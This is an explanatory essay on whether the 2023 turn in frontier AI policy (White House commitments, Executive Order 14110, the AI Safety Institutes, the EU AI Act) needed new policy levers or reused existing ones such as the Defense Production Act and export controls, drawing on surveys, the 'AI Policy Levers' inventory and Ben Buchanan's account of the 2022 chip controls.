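# Whether the 2023 turn in AI policy needed new policy instruments or reused existing ones

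## The lack-of-levers explanation and the policy tools of 2023

In the second half of 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union took their first substantial steps against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include biological or cyber attacks that an AI model makes easier to carry out, and people losing control of the systems they have built. The steps focused on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Governments had already written plenty of AI policy, mostly about discrimination, privacy and the safety of particular products, but they had done little about catastrophic risks.

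According to the lack-of-levers explanation, officials neglected catastrophic AI risk because they had no usable policy lever. A policy lever, or policy instrument, is a means by which a government can change what companies or researchers do, such as a statute, a reporting duty, a standard or a negotiated promise. No law covered the training of a model, and nobody could say what a rule should require or whom it should bind. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, complained two months before ChatGPT appeared that the standing advice on AI risk was to "worry more". If the explanation is right, governments would have acted sooner if someone had offered them a usable lever.

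A 2023 tool would support the lack-of-levers explanation if it depended on something no government had a year earlier, such as a new statute or a new way of measuring danger, and officials used the tool soon after that became available. A tool that officials assembled in a few months from powers they had held for decades, or one that had been ready but unused, would count against the explanation. A rival explanation is that safety rules typically develop after a technology is already in use and its risks have become clear, according to a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. If that is right, inaction before 2023 was ordinary, whatever levers governments held.

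### What governments adopted, and when

The main measures of 2023 fall within five months.

- 21 July: Seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments, including security testing by their own staff and by outsiders before release. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
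- 30 October: President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, in the Federal Register (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on their training and testing of very powerful models, with a provisional trigger of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- 1 November: The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) places it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate.
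- 2 November: Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute, which, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, put an existing Frontier AI Taskforce on a permanent footing.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, with extra duties for very powerful models and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Only the AI Act needed a legislature's vote. Ministers, President Biden and his departments did everything else on the list with their existing powers and budgets, or through voluntary agreements with companies. This counts against the lack-of-levers explanation, although perhaps only weak tools were available. Experts who spoke to TIME shortly after Biden signed the executive order thought he had reached the limits of his powers and that stronger measures would require an act of Congress.

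### What the thresholds count

The figures of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes how to estimate the total either from the model's architecture and the amount of training data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. The American threshold is ten times the European one, though Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

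Chip performance is the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips can carry out per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The American order used both measures, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for large clusters in a single data centre. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the rated figure is a theoretical ceiling, so real clusters are slower. At a third of that ceiling, the same training run would take about five weeks.

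Specialists sometimes confuse computing speed with total computation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the EU agreement, in places writes FLOP/s, a unit of speed, when discussing a threshold that the Act sets as a total number of operations. The distinction matters for the history of these tools because speed is a property of chips, whereas total compute measures what went into a finished model. Officials who want to restrict chips therefore use speed, and those who want to single out models can use total compute.

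Governments can restrict the sale of chips abroad through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The United States used such controls during the Cold War to limit Soviet access to military technology and to goods with both civilian and military uses. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's release, it imposed controls on semiconductor exports to China, which CSET describes as a shift toward a broader crackdown on adversaries' technology. The licence requirement depends on where the hardware goes, so an American company does not need a licence to train a model in the United States on chips it already owns.

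### Dating a tool

The natural line between old and new tools is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". After that date, it is hard to tell whether a government acted because a tool had become available or because voters and ministers had begun to care. A tool that officials could already have used in November 2022 cannot have been created because of the excitement that followed.

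A single policy tool can have parts of different ages, so the tools of 2023 can't be sorted neatly by date. The European Commission, for example, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, and asked little more of the suppliers of underlying models than that they cooperate with the companies building on them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces how the bill then changed. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. That text already extended some duties to general-purpose AI but left the details to a later act. Negotiators took up a compute threshold only late in the debate, and considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ before settling on 10²⁵. So in November 2022 the EU had a bill without a compute threshold, and member states were close to agreeing a sketchy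 rule for general-purpose AI.

The voluntary commitments also mix old and new. Governments had long obtained promises from industry, but Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the July announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. The text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. None of those three was publicly available in November 2022. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the wording had changed so that each company compared a new model with its own most advanced one.

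### The parts of a working tool

A policy tool needs four things before it can change what a company does. The government needs legal authority to act, or at least an agreement that entitles it to. It needs a trigger, so that companies know whether the tool covers them. Officials also need a way to test or measure what worries them, and a staffed body to do the work.

American drug approval has all of these. Federal law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and defines "new drug" to settle which products need approval. Clinical trials, which compare patients who take the drug with patients who do not, provide the measurement. FDA reviewers read the results and decide whether to approve the drug. Without trials, the reviewers could still refuse drugs but would have little basis for choosing which ones. The trial results, in turn, would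 not affect approval if there were no reviewers to read them.

The United States added these parts at different times. Congress passed the first general federal food and drug law in 1906, and it required no approval before sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, manufacturers began to have to show that a new drug was safe. From 1962, they also had to show that it worked. Anyone asking in 1962 whether the United States already had drug regulation would have needed a separate answer for each part, and the same goes for AI in 2022.

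Some policy tools depend more on measurement than others. CSET distinguishes performance-based regulation, which sets a standard that the product must meet, from management-based regulation, which requires a company to run internal processes such as risk analysis. A government can therefore act before anyone has a reliable test of whether a product is safe, for example by requiring the company to have a safety plan or to report what it is doing.

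Executive Order 14110 relied on old legal authority, but its numerical triggers were new. The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct and question industry for national defense, and further rules on foreign customers of American cloud services rested on emergency economic powers. The testing method was unfinished. The Federal Register text gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports but gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws), so reporting could begin about six months before the guidance was due. Until the guidance existed, companies were to hand over the results of whatever tests they had already run on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

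The British institute had roughly the opposite mix. Its founding paper set out a programme to test models for dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to help with severe harms such as weapons development or cyberattack, but gave the institute no power to compel anyone. The UK government described the institute as "not a regulator" and ruled out any responsibility for decisions on releasing a model.

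The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal authority does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the projected staffing of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

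### Power, know-how and will

A government that does nothing about a risk from AI may lack the power to act, may have the power but not know how to apply it to AI, or may know how and prefer not to. These cases look much the same from outside, and arguments about the 2023 turn often confuse them.

Lawyers can settle much of the question of legal power by reading statutes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* separates policy proposals that use existing authorities, laws or institutions from those that would create new ones. But a statute can permit a reporting duty even if no one knows what a company should report. Evidence about know-how has to come from technical work, and in 2023 it was discouraging. The July commitments, as OpenAI published them, called the evaluation of model safety and capability "an open area of scientific inquiry". The UK government warned that its own evaluations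 might fail to find the limits of what a system could do.

Political will is the hardest to observe, except when it changes and nothing else does. That happened on 20 January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The Defense Production Act did not change, and American officials knew as much about testing models as they had the day before. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a new order from June 2026, Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release but leaves them free to decline. Officials almost certainly knew about the idea of compulsory reporting when they chose a voluntary scheme, since an earlier president had already ordered it.

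For the years before 2022 the three are harder to separate, because each affects the others. Ministers have little reason to want a policy that nobody can describe, and without a minister's interest civil servants have little reason to work out the details. Yglesias's complaint in September 2022 was about both power and know-how. The fear had been that a suitable scheme was hard to specify, and that no scheme could reach a research community spread across the world.

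## The case that governments had no usable tool before 2023

Matthew Yglesias, an American policy columnist, wrote on 28 September 2022 that he wanted someone to tell him "what we should do in a policy sense about a neglected problem". He was frustrated that the usual answer was to worry more, because AI looked like an ordinary case for regulation. Leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic said there was a good chance that AI research would end terribly. American law requires computers that deal with nuclear weapons to be air-gapped, or physically cut off from other networks, but these companies did not air-gap their own systems. Yglesias blamed competition. A lab that accepted the inconvenience would lose ground to a less careful one, much as a factory that avoids poisoning the drinking water loses business to a cheaper one that pollutes.

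Governments normally solve that problem with a rule that binds every competitor. Yglesias doubted that this would work for AI, because Chinese companies could ignore an American rule and win the race. If China pollutes its own rivers, Americans still have clean water, but they would not be safe from a dangerous AI system built in China. The worldwide spread of AI research had therefore seemed to him to make regulation ineffective.

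He changed his mind when he looked at how companies make AI chips. Labs train their models on large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly designed by AMD and NVIDIA and made by manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. Losing access to Western and Taiwanese suppliers would hurt China without stopping it, since it has its own chip designers and factories. But factories for modern chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML had spent 17 years and $9 billion developing the technology, so no rival could quickly replace it. A government with influence over ASML would have some influence over who could make advanced chips anywhere in the world.

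Yglesias changed his mind because he learned a fact about an industry that made an old kind of trade restriction look relevant to AI, not because a legislature had passed anything. His column is therefore good evidence that an informed outsider struggled to find a policy idea in 2022, but weaker evidence that governments had no means of carrying one out. The United States imposed its chip controls on China within weeks.

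### A funder without clear goals

Luke Muehlhauser reported a similar difficulty while leading AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he explained that the organisation could not easily tell which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing. These are goals more specific than "prevent an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular bill or project. One of his examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

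Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder does not know whether success would do good or harm. It discourages spending because it lowers the expected benefit. Suppose a policy would do 10 units of good if it helps and 10 units of harm if it backfires. A funder who is certain that it helps expects 10 units of good. A funder who gives it a 55 per cent chance of helping expects 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 unit. The expected benefit is even lower after allowing for the chance that governments never adopt the policy.

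Muehlhauser was no more confident in his 2021 post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world held it as their main view, and that fewer still had the skills for AI governance. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He suspected they agreed less than they had a few years earlier.

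He therefore advised people who wanted to help to consider building expertise and credibility for a later "crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. If such a period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. This advice was reasonable for someone who did not know what to ask for, but it gave those who followed it little reason to draft rules in 2021.

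Some people with policy experience thought the difficulty was exaggerated. A reader who had advised governments on long-term decisions commented under the post that sensible goals had been fairly easy to find, and suggested setting clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. Muehlhauser replied that people in the field disagreed even about whether to make governments generally better informed about AI policy, though some of the doubters thought doing so was unimportant rather than harmful.

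Muehlhauser wanted goals that would clearly improve the outcome of a technology as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. Few ministers ask that much of a reporting rule or a safety test. Because their standards differ, a funder can find every option too uncertain to support while a government considers several of them reasonable.

### The survey of October and November 2022

Open Philanthropy paid for research that might clear up the confusion. It recommended a $612,185 contract with the think tank Rethink Priorities for work on AI governance, and it commissioned a survey from the same think tank. For the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, researchers contacted 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47 per cent) replied.

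The questionnaire covered 53 candidate goals, and respondents could suggest others. It also asked for each person's overall plan for managing advanced AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and when they expected AI to transform the world. Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, described the results in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. By his account, respondents rated how they would feel about Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years, on a scale from −3 to +3. He named these among the most popular:

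- more security and monitoring for very large computing clusters around the world
- a stronger belief among staff at leading labs that highly advanced AI poses massive threats
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination between the leading labs
- a lower chance of conflict between great powers.

Making AI companies more liable for harm from their products also ranked roughly in the top fifteen. Respondents disliked more government spending on general AI research and development. In their own suggestions, they proposed outside auditors for AI models or the companies that make them.

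Aird put the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread around the average, at about 1.3 points. If a goal had an average score of +1 and its scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of respondents would fall between −0.3 and +2.3, from indifference to considerable enthusiasm. Rethink Priorities also asked how likely further research or debate was to change each person's answers, and the typical reply was near the middle of the scale.

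Aird found this more encouraging than the field's reputation suggested. He thought people had overemphasized the idea that nobody could know what to do, and that respondents agreed on some goals well enough for careful work to begin. But the respondents were judging sensible spending by a funder that most of them probably trusted, and they might have been less keen on the same goals if a legislature were pursuing them.

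The survey's definition of a goal matters more than its ranking of goals for the argument that governments lacked usable tools. Rethink Priorities told respondents that an intermediate goal was less specific and less directly actionable than "a particular intervention". A respondent could therefore give cluster monitoring the top score without knowing which agency would do the monitoring, what it would look for or which law would apply. The survey measured agreement on goals and provides little information about how to achieve them.

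Aird gave better evidence on the means when he described his team's other work. In mid-2023 the team was building a single database of concrete policy ideas that the US government might adopt within five to ten years. Nobody had done this before, which he found odd and attributed to the field's small size. Even the survey results were slow to circulate. When MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced their survey on a forum that March, readers had to request access to the summary. By 24 July they had opened it to anyone with the link.

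Most respondents answered after the American chip controls of October 2022, which may have made them think more about computing hardware. Aird doubted that this explained the result, because specialists at a private meeting in September had already been enthusiastic about work on computing power. The survey closed before ChatGPT appeared. In a later comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of its authors regretted this timing, because events since then had opened "various policy windows". A policy window is a period in which political conditions make a measure easier to adopt, so the author was attributing at least part of the change in 2023 to politics.

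Another survey, published in May 2023, asked about companies and found much more agreement. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports the responses of 51 experts, out of 92 invited, to 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do. Average agreement across the statements was 85.2 per cent. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported overwhelming support for many of the practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. The two results do not show that experts had changed their minds, because it is easier to agree that a company should test its models than to agree on how a funder should spend $25 million. But they suggest that by the spring of 2023 a government looking for a list of sensible precautions could have had one.

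### Ngo's criticism

Specialists were still complaining about a shortage of proposals that autumn. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a talk on errors in AI governance at EAGxBerlin, an effective altruism conference held on 8–10 September 2023. People who discussed the talk on a forum reported that he listed a lack of concrete policy suggestions as one of the errors. He guessed that this was because people in the field had expected AI to advance very suddenly and politics to carry on as usual. Either belief could make detailed drafting seem pointless, because there would be no time to pass a law if AI advanced suddenly, and nobody would want to pass one if politics didn't change.

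Other signs also suggest that concrete advice was scarce. Alexander's *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* reports on a 2023 London talk in which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, presented his recommendations as "unusually concrete". In the forum discussion of Ngo's talk, one participant said that there was almost nobody in Washington whose job was to think about AI policy and existential risk together. People who cared about the subject had mostly tried to gain influence in government first so that they could steer the discussion later.

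Others in the same discussion thought the criticism went too far. One wrote that many people had worked on policy details or called for such work, but that it had received too little attention. Another, who knew policy work at first hand, blamed cautious funders for being reluctant to pay for contact with officials, and thought there were already more than enough proposals to get started. If that is right, part of the problem was that nobody took the existing proposals to the people who could use them.

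The date of the talk counts against the view that governments were waiting for specialists' proposals. By September 2023 the White House already had written safety commitments from seven companies, and Biden's executive order was less than two months away. Officials had begun to act while people in the field were still saying they had too little to offer.

### A missing request and a missing power

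A government may lack a request specific enough to carry out, or it may have one but lack the legal power to act on it. A well-drafted proposal solves the first problem, but the second usually requires legislation.

Nearly all the testimony above is about what people asked governments to do. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy doubted both whether some goals were achievable and whether achieving them would be good, and he dwelt on the second doubt. If he had thought that governments could not regulate AI, he would have had little reason to worry that regulation might backfire. Rethink Priorities chose its respondents for their knowledge of longtermist AI governance and did not ask them what existing statutes allowed. Advocates and funders can reliably say that they did not know what to ask for, but their testimony is weak evidence of what a government lawyer would have found. Researchers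 had already published an inventory of US policy levers over AI in 2021.

Yglesias came closest to describing a missing power when he worried that no government could regulate researchers all over the world. But his column named the companies doing much of the work: Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ten months later the White House obtained its voluntary commitments from seven companies. All except Inflection were on that list or, in Google's case, belonged to a company on it. The American government could reach most of the important developers by inviting them to Washington. It went ahead even though it still could not bind Chinese labs.

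The US government lacked the power to take stronger measures. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered in a memorandum whether the government could build a complete oversight regime for advanced AI on its existing authorities, and its short answer was "no". A comprehensive licensing programme for a transformative technology would normally require Congress to act. For anyone who thinks licensing was the only measure worth having, this supports the explanation that the government lacked usable tools. It does not explain why the government waited until 2023 to ask companies for reports or test results, since it did both without a licensing law.

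### Whether a missing request works like a missing tool

Defenders of the lack-of-levers explanation can accept all this and reply that, in practice, a power nobody has asked officials to use differs little from one they don't have. On this view, officials are busy and rarely build a policy from a general warning, but they respond to people who bring them a worked-out plan.

A good example in Muehlhauser's 2020 post is the American effort to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 of them as it broke up in 1991, and some seemed likely to end up with terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on controlling the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding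 effect" on him and other senators. He and Lugar introduced a bill in 1991 that Carter had helped draft, and Congress provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Congress could have paid for such a programme at any time that year, and it acted within months of receiving a plan from Carter and his colleagues. This fits the reply's account of how policy works. But Muehlhauser told the story to show how much a grant can achieve, and a funder has less reason to tell stories about careful reports that senators ignored. The alarm also came before the proposals. The Soviet Union was already falling apart when the foundations set up the task force, and ChatGPT had been public for almost five months when Muehlhauser published twelve ideas for US AI policy in April 2023. In both cases, the danger that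 made politicians willing to listen may also have prompted experts to write something for them.

The chip controls of October 2022 are a better example for the reply, because the research came before the policy. In his 2021 post, Muehlhauser listed CSET's studies of semiconductor supply chains, and of the policy options those supply chains created, among the most informative work he had read. A government department used that kind of option the following year, before the public excitement over ChatGPT, but the controls did not restrict American labs.

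## The case that the tools already existed in law

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford published *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021). It describes ten tools the US government could use to influence AI under existing law, many of them dating from the Cold War. The list is strong evidence that American officials had some means of acting on AI, but weaker evidence that they could have acted on the dangers that worried governments in 2023, because the paper focused on national security and competition with rival states.

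The authors began with tools they knew from earlier research and asked experts on strategic technologies to suggest others. They did not search the statutes systematically and warned that the list was incomplete. For each tool, they described the legal basis, the officials who would decide, the past uses and the likely costs. They then estimated how likely the government was to use it on AI for national security, and called these estimates subjective.

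A tool qualified only if it acted mainly on people and organisations in the United States, had a formal legal basis, worked directly and came from existing legislation. These conditions excluded diplomacy, tax incentives, informal pressure and anything Congress might pass in future. They would also have excluded the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The ten tools appear below in the paper's order, from most to least likely.

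| Tool | What the government can do with it | Likelihood of use on AI, as judged in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Pay for AI projects and influence their aims | Already in use, more use likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Block or limit foreign stakes in US companies | Already in use, more use likely |
| Export controls | Require licences for sales and transfers abroad | Already in use, more use likely |
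| Visa vetting | Refuse visas to people who might pass on technology | In limited use, more use plausible |
| Expanded visa pathways | Admit more foreign specialists | Major reforms unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Stop the disclosure of patent applications | Perhaps in use in isolated cases, extensive use highly unlikely |
| Prepublication screening | Ask researchers to submit papers for a security review | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
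| Defense Production Act | Make companies supply goods and services for national defense | Unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |
| Antitrust enforcement | Sue powerful companies, or refrain from suing them | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classify a whole field of information automatically | Very unlikely without a substantial rise in security concerns |

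Several of these tools were less ready for use than the list suggests. The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which automatically classifies information about making nuclear weapons. AI would need a similar law, which many legal experts would consider unconstitutional. Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, but AI researchers usually post their findings online almost immediately. Screening papers before publication would depend on researchers' cooperation, unless the government had funded the work. Fischer and colleagues also pointed out that private companies now led AI research and might sue or threaten to move abroad if the government pressed them too hard.

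### How the forecasts turned out

Fischer and colleagues correctly expected the government to use export controls more, though they left open whether and when it would add new ones on AI and semiconductors. In early 2021, American rules placed only minimal restrictions on GPUs but were much stricter about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after buying them. Nineteen months later, the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

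The forecast about prepublication screening is harder to judge. Fischer and colleagues were thinking of a 1980s scheme in which the National Security Agency invited cryptographers to submit papers for review before publishing them. The agency asked for few changes, and the scheme eased researchers' fears of heavier restrictions. Fischer and colleagues saw no sign of anything similar for AI, and knew of few if any AI papers that the government would have wanted to block.

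By late 2024, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntarily giving the US AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, described the arrangement in *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. This is not quite what the authors forecast, because the institute was examining models rather than papers. But in both cases a private developer volunteers unreleased work and government experts look for security problems. The arrangement also came after a large rise in official concern, which was the authors' condition for screening.

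Nobody outside government can check whether the forecast about secrecy orders came true, because officials would not disclose an order on an AI patent. In 2020 the government had 5,915 secrecy orders in force across all technologies, and only 21 applied to private inventors.

### What the authors missed in the Defense Production Act

Fischer and colleagues ranked the Defense Production Act, the basis of the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order, eighth of ten tools. They wrote that it was "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply it to AI.

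The paper's reasoning was sensible for the parts of the Defense Production Act it considered. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and give them priority, and Title III lets him pay industry to expand production. Both are most useful when the country needs more of something, which is rarely the problem with software. The paper raised the possibility of using the Act to get specialised chips for military or space equipment, or to get priority at a private data centre. It also discussed the National Defense Executive Reserve, a pool of people from industry who can join the government in an emergency. AI researchers would have to volunteer for it, and it had been underfunded and badly run even at the height of the Cold War.

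The chapter does not mention the president's power to demand information from industry, which Biden used. One of the six goals it considers is for the government to gain insight into AI research, but the only tool it lists for that goal is federal research funding. The chapter does describe its summary of the Act as incomplete.

The inventory omitted this power, but it was legally available in 2021, so the case that the tools already existed is slightly stronger than the inventory suggests. In practice, though, the omission gives some support to the other side. Eight specialists searched the Act for ways to influence AI, consulted other experts, and missed the use a president would make of it two and a half years later. A busy official with less interest in the subject would probably have missed it too.

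The forecast that the government was unlikely to use the Act without a substantial rise in security concerns holds up better than the remark about imagination. The government did not use the Act on AI developers until concern had risen sharply.

### The 2018 review of emerging technologies

Export controls are better evidence than the Defense Production Act, because the government was already applying them to AI before ChatGPT. The United States has had peacetime export controls since 1949. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorised the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

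In November 2018, the US Commerce Department asked the public to help identify emerging technologies that might need export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists 14 broad categories. One is AI and machine learning, which has 11 parts, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, natural language processing, AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. A technology might qualify if it could contribute to conventional weapons, intelligence gathering, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or give the United States a military advantage. Officials therefore had a statute that covered the technology underlying ChatGPT, and a list that included it, four years before ChatGPT was released.

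Officials made little use of their powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The law required them to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, and whether controls would slow its development in the United States or stop it from spreading. As Fischer and colleagues recount, the Commerce Department received 245 comments, and many researchers and companies objected that controls would restrict the exchange of ideas, make recruitment harder and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google, Facebook and OpenAI all submitted comments. By February 2019, a White House technology official was saying that the final list of controlled technologies would be much shorter.

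The department began to issue controls on emerging technologies only in 2020. The first controls from the review covered chemical weapons precursors and biological equipment. Later ones included software and techniques for making advanced chips, but not AI models. The department restricted one kind of AI software, for analysing geospatial imagery, in January 2020, but outside the review.

Congress had supplied the legal power at the start, so a shortage of it cannot explain this result. Officials had difficulty deciding which parts of a broad and mostly civilian field to restrict, and the companies they would have restricted told them the cost would be high. The review therefore supports the view that authority existed, but it also shows that authority alone did not produce a policy.

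### The decision of October 2022

In October 2022, officials who knew what they wanted used the same legal authority to impose the chip controls. Buchanan, who was one of them, described the decision at CSIS in December 2024 and again a year later in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview for a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. He is proud of the policy, so he has a reason to present it as farsighted. But his 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs* argued that American policy should concentrate on computing power instead of data, which supports his claim about what he believed before he joined the government.

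He says two events in 2020 persuaded him and others who were about to enter the Biden administration. Researchers who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, the mathematical relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. OpenAI then released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, which suggested that spending more on computing would continue to improve performance.

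A small group with these views arrived at the White House in 2021. Buchanan's list of its members includes Saif Khan, who co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* with seven others, so at least one member had studied the government's tools and was in a position to recommend them. Most senior officials were occupied with Covid, Afghanistan and later Ukraine, but Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was willing to listen.

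The last stage was fairly quick. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* reports that about six months before the full policy was announced, two White House officials told Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, that they were planning something big and would need his help. The first restrictions on Nvidia and AMD became public on 1 September 2022 and caused several weeks of confusion and criticism, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. The full policy followed on 7 October.

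This time the department used an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force while it is still inviting public comments. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day of the announcement, and restrictions on advanced chips followed two weeks later. The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act, which had produced little AI regulation since 2018.

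Buchanan told ChinaTalk that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted, because he and others had written about it in 2019 and 2020. He recalled that when he made a point in a meeting, a colleague replied that the professor had worked out the theory, but they were dealing with practice. When the interviewer asked why the process was so cumbersome, he said that the controls would affect Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and would cut off an enormous country from an important technology. He thought it fair that such a proposal should have to survive a lot of scrutiny, and he did not mention any gap in the law.

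He thought the best argument against the controls was that the government could not enforce them, because the responsible agency was chronically short of money. He rejected that argument, but he regretted some of the technical choices and would have preferred the chip measure that the government adopted in 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine* reports that remaining loopholes let Chinese firms make important advances in chip manufacturing. The government acted with an imperfect rule and an underfunded agency, then revised the rule, and it could have treated other risks from AI in the same way.

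Opinions differ on whether the administration should have acted sooner. Buchanan would have liked to do more, and faster. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought it got the timing right despite some flaws in the policy.

### What the chip controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, improve military planning and autonomous weapons, and monitor its own citizens. AI is prominent in this explanation as something a rival government might use well, but the explanation does not mention the risk that people might lose control of an AI system.

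In speeches that autumn, Sullivan set out the wider strategy behind the controls. In September he called for "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Earlier policy had tried to keep China only a generation or two behind in semiconductors. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* counts AI among the technologies he had in mind. Days after the controls were announced, in a speech reported by the NZ Herald, he described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of critical technologies.

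Officials may have had other motives. At the CSIS event Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre, pointed out that a regulation must state legally sufficient reasons, but not every reason its drafters had. He asked Buchanan whether he had been thinking about increasingly general AI models in 2022. Buchanan said he had long believed that such models mattered for national security, but he would not speak for his colleagues. He said the facts about Chinese military use were beyond dispute and were "kind of all you need". A year later he told ChinaTalk that the controls made sense without any assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all mental tasks.

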